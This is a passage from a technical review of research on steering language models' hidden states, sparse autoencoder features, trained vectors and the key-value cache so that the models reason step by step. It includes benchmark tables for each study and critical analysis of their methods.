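On average, steering beat the prompt by 1 to 2 points. Zhang and Viteri count steering as better on all four benchmarks for Mistral, but they use the better of the two injection methods on each benchmark. Single injection beat the prompt on two benchmarks, and continuous injection beat it on three. They searched over layers and strengths for the vector but compared it with only one prompt. Since the wording of a prompt can change accuracy by much more than 2 points, a similar search over prompts might have eliminated the difference.

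We can't tell from this comparison how often steering made the model reason when it would otherwise have answered directly. Zhang and Viteri give no results for the unsteered model without a chain-of-thought prompt, and they did not count how many replies contained reasoning. In one of their examples, the unsteered Mistral already wrote out its steps, and steering corrected a mistake in them. The problem was to count the players and coaches at a basketball tournament where four schools each send a girls' and a boys' team, with five players and a coach per team. The unsteered model counted only one team per school and got 24, while the steered model counted both and got the correct answer, 48.

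### Contrasting good reasoning with bad

The two sets of hidden states can also come from sources other than a pair of instructions. In *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025) wanted a direction for successful reasoning. They contrasted the final token's hidden states on problems a model solved with those on either problems it got wrong or strings of 75 random characters. They had first tried asking the model for wrong answers, but giving a wrong answer on request may itself take good reasoning.

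Besides the difference of means, they used principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the paired differences vary most. They added the resulting vector only at the middle layer. The models were Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B, two base models built for research, and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

The gains were mostly small. The Pythia models could do only the easiest task, completing a sentence with the right name, and steering helped them slightly. Mistral improved on simple deductions (mice are afraid of wolves and Gertrude is a mouse, so what is Gertrude afraid of?) and on GSM8K. But its GSM8K accuracy rose and fell unevenly as the steering strength changed, so a strength that worked well may have done so partly by chance.

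The GSM8K improvement also came at a negative strength, −2.6 in the published examples. Principal component analysis finds a line without determining which end is positive, so the negative sign alone does not show that pushing the model away from good reasoning helped. Someone has to test both directions to interpret the sign. The difference of means avoids this problem because its vector always points from the second set of states to the first.

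A vector from the deduction task raised GSM8K accuracy almost as much as a vector from GSM8K itself. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector captures something shared by different reasoning tasks. When the contrast is random characters, the vector may partly separate ordinary text from gibberish, which could also explain the result.

They also measured how far steering shifted the model's output probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. On the deduction task, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the steering strength, so doubling the strength about quadrupled the divergence. Small increases in strength are therefore riskier when the strength is already high.

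### Fitting the push to the question

A fixed vector gives every question the same push, even if the model was about to reason anyway. In *Prototype-Based Dynamic Steering for Large Language Models*, Kayan and Zhang (2025) compute a different push for each question:

1. For each training question, subtract the hidden state under a neutral prompt from the state under "Let's think step by step", both at the prompt's last token.
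2. Sort these differences into $k$ clusters, and take the average of each cluster as a prototype $\mu_j$. Each prototype is supposed to represent one style of reasoning.
3. For a new question, record the hidden state $h$ at the last token, project it onto every prototype and add up the projections:

$$v(h) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{h\cdot\mu_j}{\mu_j\cdot\mu_j}\,\mu_j.$$

4. Add $c\,v(h)$ to the hidden state for the first output token only.

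The method was tested at layer 16 of Llama 3 8B with three prompts: one that asks for reasoning steps, a neutral one, and one that asks for an immediate answer. AQuA-RAT is a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Prompt | GSM8K: none | GSM8K: fixed vector | GSM8K: prototypes | AQuA-RAT: none | AQuA-RAT: fixed vector | AQuA-RAT: prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
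| Step by step | 71 | 75 | 78 | 49 | 50 | 53 |
| Neutral | 68 | 74 | 78 | 46 | 50 | 53 |
| Immediate answer | 11 | 18 | 21 | 29 | 30 | 31 |

The GSM8K gains over no steering are large enough to be reliable on 1,319 questions, but AQuA-RAT has only 254, so a 3-point difference there is about eight questions. On five BIG-Bench tasks, the prototypes' main advantage over the fixed vector was doing less harm. With the neutral prompt, for example, the fixed vector lowered accuracy on an event-ordering task from 57.0% to 50.5%, while the prototypes raised it to 58.5%.

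Kayan and Zhang regard the last row of the table as their most important result, because accuracy on GSM8K nearly doubled even though the prompt forbade elaboration. They conclude that steering strengthens reasoning that the model does not write down. But they give no reply lengths for this prompt and did not count how many replies contained steps. Models often write out steps despite being told not to, and the same gain could occur if steering made them do so more often.

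With the neutral prompt, the unsteered model already wrote an average of 287 tokens per AQuA-RAT problem, and steering reduced this to 255. Steering therefore did not have to overcome collapsed reasoning there, and it may not be able to. The formula adds the largest vectors to states that already point towards reasoning, so it may therefore change the state least when the model is about to skip its steps. With a single prototype (3,0), it would add (1,0) to the direct state (1,2) from the earlier example and (4,0) to the reasoning state (4,2).

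It's also unclear whether the prototypes represent different styles of reasoning. The angles between them were only 8 to 22 degrees, so they all point in nearly the same direction, and the vector added to the hidden state varies between questions mostly in size. Kayan and Zhang found that scaling every prototype to length 1 didn't change the results. The formula guarantees this, because multiplying $\mu_j$ by any nonzero number leaves the projection unchanged, so the finding doesn't support their interpretation that direction matters more than size.

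### Limiting how far the state can move

The second remedy keeps the hidden state close to where it started. Wang, Ma and Xu (2026), in *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, train a classifier $f$ that estimates the probability that a hidden state comes from a reply with reasoning. They then look for the state $h$ that maximises

$$\log f(h) - \lambda\,\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h-h_0\rVert^2,$$

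where $h_0$ is the original state and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving away from it. At each token, the method works as follows in every selected layer:

1. If the classifier gives the state a probability of at least 0.5, leave it alone.
2. Otherwise, move the state a small step in the direction that increases the objective most, with some random noise.
3. Stop once the probability exceeds 0.9, or after 200 steps.

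In the two-number example, suppose the classifier already gives (4,2) a probability of 0.9. Moving on to (13,2) could raise $\log f$ by at most 0.11, since a probability cannot exceed 1. With the researchers' setting of $\lambda = 0.01$, the penalty for moving away from (1,2) would rise from 0.045 to 0.72, which is more than the possible gain.

To train the classifier, Wang and colleagues sampled several replies from Mistral-7B to each GSM8K training problem. GPT-4 separated replies with explicit steps and a correct solution from those with a bare answer or irrelevant text. The team used the same 2,000 pairs of replies for all four base models. The comparison method is a difference-of-means vector with a strength of 1. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

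| Base model | GSM8K: none | GSM8K: fixed vector | GSM8K: optimised | MultiArith: none | MultiArith: fixed vector | MultiArith: optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 10.5 | 16.7 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 49.3 | 50.6 | 51.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 91.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 11.3 | 13.4 | 17.2 | 15.6 | 17.9 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 21.6 | 23.6 | 28.8 | 30.6 | 35.6 | 45.1 |

Optimisation beat the fixed vector in every row, although a strength of 1 may not have suited that vector. In a separate test, the researchers varied the strength of another fixed vector, obtained from a linear classifier. Accuracy improved up to a strength of about 2 but stayed below that of the optimised states. At higher strengths, accuracy collapsed to below the unsteered model's and the text deteriorated badly, as the (13,2) example would suggest.

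The optimised replies still contained little reasoning. GPT-4o scored Mistral's GSM8K replies from 0 for a direct answer to 1 for a detailed chain of thought, and they averaged 0.25 at the standard stopping point. Pushing the classifier's probability to 0.99 raised the average to 0.27. The classifier may assign a high probability even when a reader would see little reasoning, and its training examples mixed the presence of steps with their correctness. Wang and colleagues used a bare question-and-answer format throughout and did not compare the method with a chain-of-thought prompt or worked examples. Those are the obvious alternatives for a base model, and neither needs a classifier.

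### Vectors learned by training

A researcher can also learn the vector by trial and error instead of computing it from pairs of prompts. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) added one trainable vector at the end of every layer and froze the rest of the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, this adds 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, for a total of 131,072, or about 0.0016% of the model's parameters.

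The vectors were trained with reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a solution earns a reward of 1 if it contains the correct answer in a box and 0 otherwise. Training then makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct solution counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. The procedure doesn't reward reasoning directly, so reasoning steps become more common only if they lead to correct answers.

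The table shows the average percent accuracy over eight sampled replies per problem. Full training means training all parameters in the same way. In each case, the researchers trained and tested on separate problems from the same benchmark.

| Model | GSM8K: before | GSM8K: vectors | GSM8K: full training | MATH: before | MATH: vectors | MATH: full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 | 1.5 | 51.4 | 44.5 |
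| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 | 28.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 0.8 | 22.1 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 32.5 | 50.8 | 52.4 |

The vectors came within 7 points of full training in every case and beat it once. Sinii and colleagues argue that the models must already have had the necessary skills, because they assume a vector can only amplify existing features.

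The base models could do much better than the first column shows. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B solves 51.9% of GSM8K and Llama-3.1-8B solves 45.6% with a different prompt, greedy decoding and a language model as the grader. Much of the apparent gain in the base models probably came from learning to finish a solution and put the answer in a box. The result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 66% before training, is a better guide to how much the vectors improve reasoning.

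### A vector that does the work of one word

The follow-up study, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* by Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), examines what such vectors do inside two models. The researchers trained vectors in all layers together, and also trained a single vector in one layer at a time. The scores are average percentages over six mathematics benchmarks. Except in the second row, the models sampled their replies at a temperature of 1.

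| Setup | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| No vector, greedy decoding | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| One vector in one middle layer | 40.0 (layer 14) | 24.7 (layer 9) |
| Vectors in all layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full training | 43.8 | 26.4 |

Greedy decoding alone raised both scores by about 10 points, so training works partly by making the model choose less randomly. Llama's vectors added only 4.3 points over greedy decoding.

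The last-layer vector is the easiest to interpret, because no later layer processes it. If $W$ is the matrix that turns the final hidden state into a score for each token, then (leaving out a normalisation step)

$$W(h+s) = Wh + Ws.$$

The vector $s$ adds the same amount to a given token's score at every position. In Qwen, it mainly favoured the word "To", and its effect fell mostly on the first token of the reply, where "To" was already a plausible start. The vector raised the average score from 14.3% to 29.4%. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt raised it by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the corresponding word was "Step", and under greedy decoding, adding it to the prompt worked better than the vector.

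A one-word prefill can therefore produce much of the gain from a trained last-layer vector. It can't replace all steering, because vectors in the middle layers produced much larger gains, which the researchers could not trace to particular words or components. Still, when a vector improves reasoning, it is worth checking which opening words it promotes and trying them as a prefill.

Vectors trained for one model sometimes work in related models, which saves repeating the training. Vectors from the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model gave its instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. Transfer was weaker between other pairs, and vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

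### Whether base models lack only the timing

If a few vectors can make a base model reason, perhaps it already has the individual behaviours, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and lacks only a sense of when to use them. Venhoff and colleagues tested this idea by building hybrids of a base model and a reasoning model trained from it:

1. Sort the sentences in the reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 kinds, using a small sparse autoencoder (a separate network that describes each hidden state by a few active features).
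2. For each kind, train a steering vector that makes the base model's next token more like the reasoning model's.
3. Run both models on a new problem. Wherever they predict the same next token, write it.
4. Wherever they disagree, use the reasoning model's hidden state to identify the kind of step, add the matching vector to the base model, and let the base model write the token. A small network sets the strength.

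The measure of success is the share of the gap in accuracy that the hybrid closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}.$$

Some of the reasoning models came from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family and were trained by reinforcement learning alone. Others were distilled from DeepSeek-R1. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Base model | Reasoning training | GSM8K: base | GSM8K: hybrid | GSM8K: reasoning model | GSM8K: gap recovered | MATH-500: gap recovered |
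|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reinforcement | 25.0 | 43.2 | 47.0 | 83 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement | 51.9 | 68.1 | 74.7 | 71 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement | 71.5 | 90.7 | 93.4 | 88 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | 74.0 | 73.5 | 90.8 | −3 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 45.6 | 44.0 | 94.3 | −3 | 1 |
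| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 32 | 15 |

Averaged over all models and three benchmarks, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained with reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled models. The cleanest comparison is at 32 billion parameters, where both kinds of reasoning model started from the same base model. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation teaches new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may have failed to capture what the distilled models learned.

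The design supports a fairly strong claim for the models trained by reinforcement learning, because the hybrids steered only 5% to 12% of tokens and the reasoning model could not have determined the answers with so few vectors to choose from. The 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter hybrids normally recovered about 77% of the gap, and control tests on them show that the content of the vectors matters. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced recovery to between 20% and 28%, and using random vectors made the hybrids worse than the base models. Steering at random positions removed the whole gain in the smaller hybrid and left 28% in the larger.

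The hybrid still relies heavily on the reasoning model, which marks every point where the base model would have diverged from it, identifies the kind of step to take, and supplied the training signal for both the vectors and their strengths. The hybrid is an experiment on what training teaches, not a shortcut for users, since anyone who can run it already has the reasoning model. Its results also come only from mathematics.

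Sinii and colleagues' results complicate the idea that timing is what the base model lacks. Their vectors are the same at every token, so they contain no information about timing, yet they brought Qwen2.5-1.5B to 73.8% on GSM8K. The hybrid built on the same base model reached 68.1%, and the reasoning model reached 74.7%. These figures are not strictly comparable because the scoring differed and Sinii and colleagues trained on GSM8K problems. Still, adding the same vector at every token can have different effects at different tokens, as the last-layer vector did with "To", and the base model may supply much of the timing itself once it is steered towards reasoning.

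Other evidence suggests that representing a behaviour isn't always enough for a model to produce it. In work listed by MATS, an AI safety training programme, Ward and colleagues studied a direction in a base model linked to backtracking, or abandoning one line of reasoning to try another. Adding this direction did not make the base model backtrack. They suggest that reasoning training builds new circuits from existing representations.

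How easily a model can produce behaviour it already has seems to matter a great deal, at least in models with a reasoning switch. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examines reinforcement learning with the reasoning mode turned off. Much of the improvement came from behaviour the model had already shown with the mode on, which training made easier to produce with it off.

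## Starting reasoning through a single internal feature

An averaged steering vector may push a model towards long replies or numbered steps as well as reasoning. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of features, can help to separate these effects. A researcher can then increase one feature without changing the others.

*Right Token, Right Time* (2026) gives the usual argument for the method, which is that a direction built from a few features specific to a behaviour should carry less unrelated content than an averaged vector. This depends on the autoencoder having a feature for reasoning itself, not only features for things that tend to accompany it.

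### How a sparse autoencoder splits a hidden state

The encoder turns the hidden state $h$ into a much longer list $z$, in which nearly all entries are zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\phi$ sets most values to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activity of one feature, and each feature has a fixed direction, stored in $W_{\text{dec}}$. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their activity. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

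$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with feature activity, so the network learns to describe each state with only a few features. Some autoencoders instead keep a fixed number of features, such as the 192 most active.

Suppose one feature, with direction (1,0), becomes active when a model starts to work through a problem. Another, with direction (0,1), becomes active when a reply needs numbered stages. If the chain-of-thought prompt activates both, the averaged difference might be (3,2), whereas raising only the first feature would add (3,0). Training doesn't label the features, so someone has to work out what each one does by looking at when it is active and what happens when it is changed.

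### Finding the feature and raising it once

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Beyond Chain-of-Thought*, used sparse autoencoders to make six chat models reason under a direct prompt. They took published autoencoders for the Llama and Gemma models and trained their own for Qwen3. The method works as follows:

1. Run 1,000 training questions from GSM8K with a direct prompt and with a chain-of-thought prompt. At one layer in the middle or later part of the model, encode the hidden state from the first generation step.
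2. For each feature $k$, subtract its average activity under the direct prompt from its average under the chain-of-thought prompt, and keep the features with the largest differences in either direction:

$$\Delta z_k = \mu_k(\text{steps}) - \mu_k(\text{direct}).$$

3. Raise each of these candidates on its own while the model answers training questions, and keep those that consistently help.
4. On a new question with the direct prompt, raise the chosen feature at the first generated token only. If $a_k$ is the feature's value before $\phi$ acts on it, the new value is

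$$\tilde a_k = a_k + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[|a_k|\big].$$

5. Decode the features with and without this change, and add only the difference to the hidden state:

$$\tilde h = h + \big(\hat h_{\text{steered}} - \hat h\big).$$

Step 3 is necessary because the two prompts differ in more than the request for steps. The chain-of-thought prompt also sets out three stages and specifies a closing sentence, so step 2 will also pick up features that respond to those instructions.

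Step 4 uses the average size of $a_k$ to match the push to the feature's own scale. It adds the push to the feature's value instead of multiplying the value, so the push can work even when the feature is inactive.

Step 5 keeps the autoencoder's reconstruction errors out of the model. Suppose the state (1,2) is imperfectly reconstructed as (0.9, 1.7), and raising the feature changes the reconstruction to (2.9, 1.7). Replacing the state with this second reconstruction would unintentionally lower the second number from 2 to 1.7. Adding the difference between the two reconstructions, (2,0), to the original state instead gives (3,2). This is much the same as adding an ordinary steering vector that points along the feature's direction, so the autoencoder is mainly useful for finding that direction.

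The two Llama models needed only one feature, but He and colleagues raised five features in each Qwen3 model and ten in each Gemma model.

### Accuracy and length on GSM8K

Each cell gives accuracy in percent and the average number of tokens in the reply.

| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | Chain-of-thought prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9 / 14 | 60.6 / 357 | 59.7 / 400 | 59.6 / 393 |
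| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 / 32 | 60.0 / 141 | 61.1 / 421 | 62.5 / 422 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4 / 6 | 74.0 / 243 | 78.1 / 193 | 82.8 / 232 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 / 17 | 73.3 / 83 | 79.3 / 234 | 84.1 / 227 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2 / 5 | 70.9 / 101 | 92.7 / 181 | 92.8 / 168 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7 / 12 | 88.8 / 53 | 96.1 / 268 | 96.5 / 257 |

Steering a single feature once, at the first token, raised accuracy under the direct prompt by 26 to 66 points. Replies also became longer, which suggests that the models had begun to write out steps. The features came from arithmetic problems but also helped on a logical-deduction task from BIG-Bench Hard, where Llama-3.1-8B, for example, improved from 50.8% to 61.6%.

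The chain-of-thought prompt was still more accurate in five of the six models, by 1 point (Qwen3-4B) to 22 points (Gemma-3-12B). *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar result on AxBench, which tests whether a method can bring a given concept into a model's text. Steering with sparse autoencoders worked much better there than earlier research had reported but still fell short of prompting.

Steered replies were often much shorter than replies to a chain-of-thought prompt, although Gemma-3-4B's were longer. He and colleagues suggest that the feature may partly separate reasoning from spelling it out. A simpler explanation is that the steered models were still told to answer without explanations, while the chain-of-thought prompt required three stages. Comparing steering with a prompt that asks for brief steps would be fairer.

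Steering also overrode Qwen3's command for turning off reasoning. The direct prompt for the Qwen3 models included instructions to leave out reasoning, analysis and intermediate steps, and ended with /no_think, yet the steered 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote 25 times as many tokens as the unsteered one. Qwen3's chat template also has a setting that turns off reasoning by prefilling an empty reasoning trace. The prompt did not do this, and steering might be less effective against it.

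### Random features, averaged vectors and suppression

To test whether any strong disturbance would stop Llama-3.1-8B from answering immediately, He and colleagues raised random active features from the same layer in ten runs. Accuracy averaged 26.1%, barely above the 24.5% without steering, and replies averaged 29 tokens, so the choice of feature matters.

As a harder test, He and colleagues compared the autoencoder's features with a difference-of-means vector computed from the last token of the two prompts. They tuned the vector's strength for each model and added it at the first generation step. It raised Llama-3.1-8B to 68.4%, achieving 90% of the gain from the single feature, but had no effect on Qwen3-4B, where the five features added 25.5 points.

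So the features had a clear advantage in one of these two models. The comparison may favour them, because the researchers tested both the features and the averaged vector at the layer where useful features appeared most consistently. A search over layers, like Zhang and Viteri's, might have found a better layer for the averaged vector.

He and colleagues also suppressed the features while the models answered a chain-of-thought prompt. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, but the replies did not get shorter. If the features only switched reasoning on, suppressing them should have produced short, direct answers. The long replies with wrong answers suggest that suppression damaged the reasoning itself or the model's text in general.

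*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports similar damage in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, where suppressing the most active features disrupted the format of replies along with the reasoning, and made the replies longer and less informative. Disrupted reasoning after a feature is suppressed is therefore weak evidence that the feature is specific to reasoning, unless the model can still write normally without it.

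### GPQA and a possible length limit

Steering brought little or no gain on GPQA, the four-option science test. The cells again give accuracy and average tokens.

| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.7 / 7 | 24.7 / 237 | 15.6 / 508 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.8 / 8 | 27.7 / 418 | 18.8 / 510 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.8 / 3 | 21.7 / 353 | 26.2 / 291 |
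| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.7 / 2 | 28.2 / 43 | 20.7 / 423 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.3 / 2 | 33.3 / 18 | 24.4 / 404 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41.9 / 2 | 44.9 / 47 | 19.7 / 495 |

The best result was a gain of 3 points for the largest model, or six of the 198 questions. He and colleagues conclude that GPQA depends less on multi-step reasoning, so the features add little. In one of their examples, a steered model writes that the question needs no step-by-step reasoning.

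But the last column looks more like the result of a length limit. Qwen3-4B's replies to the chain-of-thought prompt averaged 510 tokens, with a standard deviation of only 12. Replies to hard science questions would normally vary far more. He et al. don't state a limit, but if it was 512 tokens, nearly all of these replies must have reached it. Five of the six models also scored below the 25% expected from guessing, which is consistent with many replies being cut off before they gave an answer.

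A test in the appendix supports this explanation. The researchers steered a Llama 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose replies were much longer. On GPQA, it scored 34.3% with the direct prompt (averaging 105 tokens per reply), 41.4% with steering (3,742 tokens) and 42.9% with the chain-of-thought prompt (3,573 tokens). Reasoning did help on GPQA when the model had room to finish, and steering produced most of that benefit, though it saved no tokens compared with the chain-of-thought prompt.

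A limit on reply length may also have affected the GSM8K results for Qwen3. The chain-of-thought prompt turned on the models' reasoning mode, which usually produces long traces, yet the replies averaged only 400 to 421 tokens. Qwen3-4B's accuracy of 61.1% is also suspiciously low, since the same model solved 90.0% of GSM8K in Lei and colleagues' tests, even when told to give only the answer. If truncation lowered the chain-of-thought scores, the near-tie between steering and prompting in the Qwen3 models is weak evidence about which works better. The Llama and Gemma results on GSM8K are more reliable because those models' replies were much shorter.

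### A switch for reasoning or a cue for an opening word

He and colleagues regard the feature as a trigger for a reasoning mode, and their timing results fit this idea. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gain from steering the single feature dropped sharply if steering came after the first token of the reply, and it soon disappeared. Some direct replies are only about three tokens long, so later steering comes after the model has answered. Raising the top ten features together still worked later in the reply and led to longer replies.

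The evidence from the feature's natural activity is less convincing. On 200 GSM8K questions, its peak activity in the first 20 tokens averaged 0.10 with a chain-of-thought prompt and 0.01 with a direct prompt. The correlation between activity and prompt type was statistically reliable but only 0.14, so the prompt accounted for about 2% of the variation in activity. The feature's activity was also unrelated to whether the answer was correct. Raising its activity can start reasoning, but a chain-of-thought prompt probably works mostly through other features.

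Another result suggests that the feature may play a more modest role, largely changing the opening word of the response, as Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vectors did. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B's most probable first tokens for a GSM8K problem included "$", "16" and "12". With steering, the most probable was "Let". A prefill such as "Let's think step by step" might therefore have much the same effect.

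In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain why an autoencoder might find such cues more easily than reasoning itself. Suppose reasoning text always has a cue of size 1 along one direction, and everything else about the reasoning varies over 100 other directions, with a typical size of 0.1 in each. The two parts have the same total squared size, since $1^2 = 100 \times 0.1^2$. In their simplified model, the penalty for active features subtracts a fixed amount from each one and sets anything smaller to zero. If that amount is 0.3, the cue shrinks to 0.7 and almost everything else becomes zero.

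To test real features, the researchers selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then took a few of the words that most activated each feature and inserted them into text without reasoning. The inserted words noticeably activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

They examined 248 of the remaining features more closely. For each one, Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, tried to write non-reasoning text that would activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that would not. It found counterexamples for all 248. Many of the features responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks". The test is very strict, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find exceptions. The results also don't rule out that reasoning is spread over many features, none of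 which would pass the test alone.

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with its top three features, one at a time. Accuracy on GPQA fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% or 13.6%, depending on the feature, and none of them improved the model's score on the 2024 AIME. This doesn't contradict the GSM8K gains, because Ma and colleagues used harder benchmarks and selected the features only for their activity, without the trial in step 3 of He and colleagues' method. But it shows that a feature can separate reasoning from other text very well and still be useless or harmful for steering.

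### Moving features between two runs

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, tested how widely the useful information is spread. Instead of raising a feature by a chosen amount, they copied feature values from one run of a model to another. They used two base models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters:

1. Run a GSM8K problem once on its own and once after three worked examples.
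2. At the last token of each prompt, encode the hidden state in layer 2.
3. In the features from the plain run, replace a chosen set $S$ with the values from the run with examples.
4. Decode the result, pass it through the remaining layers and measure the change in the log-probability of the correct answer:

$$\Delta\log P = \log P_{\text{patched}}(\text{answer}) - \log P_{\text{baseline}}(\text{answer}).$$

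In the larger model, copying the two features that differed most raised the log-probability of the correct answer by about 2.5 or 3.2, depending on the size of the autoencoder. If these are natural logarithms, the correct answer became roughly 12 or 25 times as probable. Copying more features did not help further. In the smaller model, the same procedure usually lowered the log-probability. With the smaller autoencoder, it eventually fell by about 8, and on individual problems it changed by as much as 30 in either direction.

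Chen and colleagues first called this difference a "clear scale threshold", but in the 2026 version they describe only a contrast between the two sizes. The later wording is more accurate, since results from two models can't establish whether there is a threshold or where it lies.

In Pythia-2.8B, random sets of features often worked better than the features whose activity differed most. In one case, the gain rose from 1.2 to 4.3. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. That would make it harder to find a single feature for reasoning by ranking differences in activity.

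The design could also explain the result. Chen and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for the two kinds of prompt, and feature 50 in one need not correspond to feature 50 in the other. If they encoded each run with its own autoencoder, they may have been copying values between unrelated features, in which case randomly chosen features could easily do as well as ranked ones. They also passed on the decoded state itself, so reconstruction error may have affected the results. Inputs were limited to 256 tokens, which three worked examples can easily fill.

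Their measure is also weak evidence of whether the models started reasoning, since the models didn't have to write any steps. It records how probable the correct answer became, and a very improbable answer can become 25 times as probable without the model ever giving it.

### Filtering features by comparing two kinds of reasoning

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, tried to remove irrelevant features by changing which texts they compared. They had GPT-4.1 describe the solution to each of 100 mathematics problems once in words and once in symbols, then ranked features by the absolute difference in activity between the two versions. Features for commas and sentence breaks are about equally active in both, so they rank low.

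Steering with one of the top features usually raised accuracy by a few points. On 300 GSM8K problems, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 60.3% to 62.7%, a version of it distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 82.7% to 85.7%, and Gemma-2-9B from 88.0% to 90.7%. These gains amount to seven to nine problems each, and the researchers used the same 300 problems to look for good features and steering strengths, so some of the improvement may be due to chance. Steering too strongly made the models write meaningless text.

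Both versions of each solution contain reasoning, so this contrast cannot isolate the difference between reasoning and answering directly. It is better suited to improving the reasoning steps of a model that already writes them out.

Li and colleagues also developed a variant for models without an autoencoder. It looks for the direction $u$ of length 1 along which the average hidden states of the verbal and symbolic versions, $x_p$ and $y_p$, differ most:

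$$\max_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\ \sum_{p=1}^{N}\big(u\cdot(x_p-y_p)\big)^2.$$

This is close to the principal component analysis that Højer and colleagues used. The researchers tried the ten best directions of this kind. On the distilled Llama model, this variant matched the autoencoder on GSM8K, beat it by 2 to 3 points on two other benchmarks and trailed it by 0.4 points on the fourth. It also raised the GSM8K accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 70.0% to 74.0%. If a small model has no published autoencoder, directions computed from its hidden states are therefore worth trying before training an autoencoder.

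## Changing the key-value cache once

A researcher can change the key-value cache once, before the reply begins, instead of changing hidden states. Every later token then attends to the changed entry. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) use this method, which they call cache steering, to make small models reason.

### From worked examples to a change in the cache

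1. Give GPT-4o training questions with their correct answers, and have it write the reasoning steps in between.
2. Build $N$ pairs of prompts. Each prompt contains several answered questions and then a new one without an answer. In the positive prompt $p^+$, the answered questions include the steps. In the negative prompt $p^-$, they have only the answers. Keep everything else the same.
3. Run the model on both prompts and record the key $k_l$ and value $v_l$ of the last token in every layer $l$. In a chat model, this token usually belongs to the marker that opens the model's turn.
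4. Average the differences:

$$S^k_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(k_l(p_i^+)-k_l(p_i^-)\big), \qquad S^v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(v_l(p_i^+)-v_l(p_i^-)\big).$$

5. Let the model read a new question, without any examples. Then change the stored key $K_l$ and value $V_l$ of the corresponding token in every layer, using separate strengths for each:

$$K_l^* = K_l + c^k S^k_l, \qquad V_l^* = V_l + c^v S^v_l.$$

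6. Generate the reply normally.

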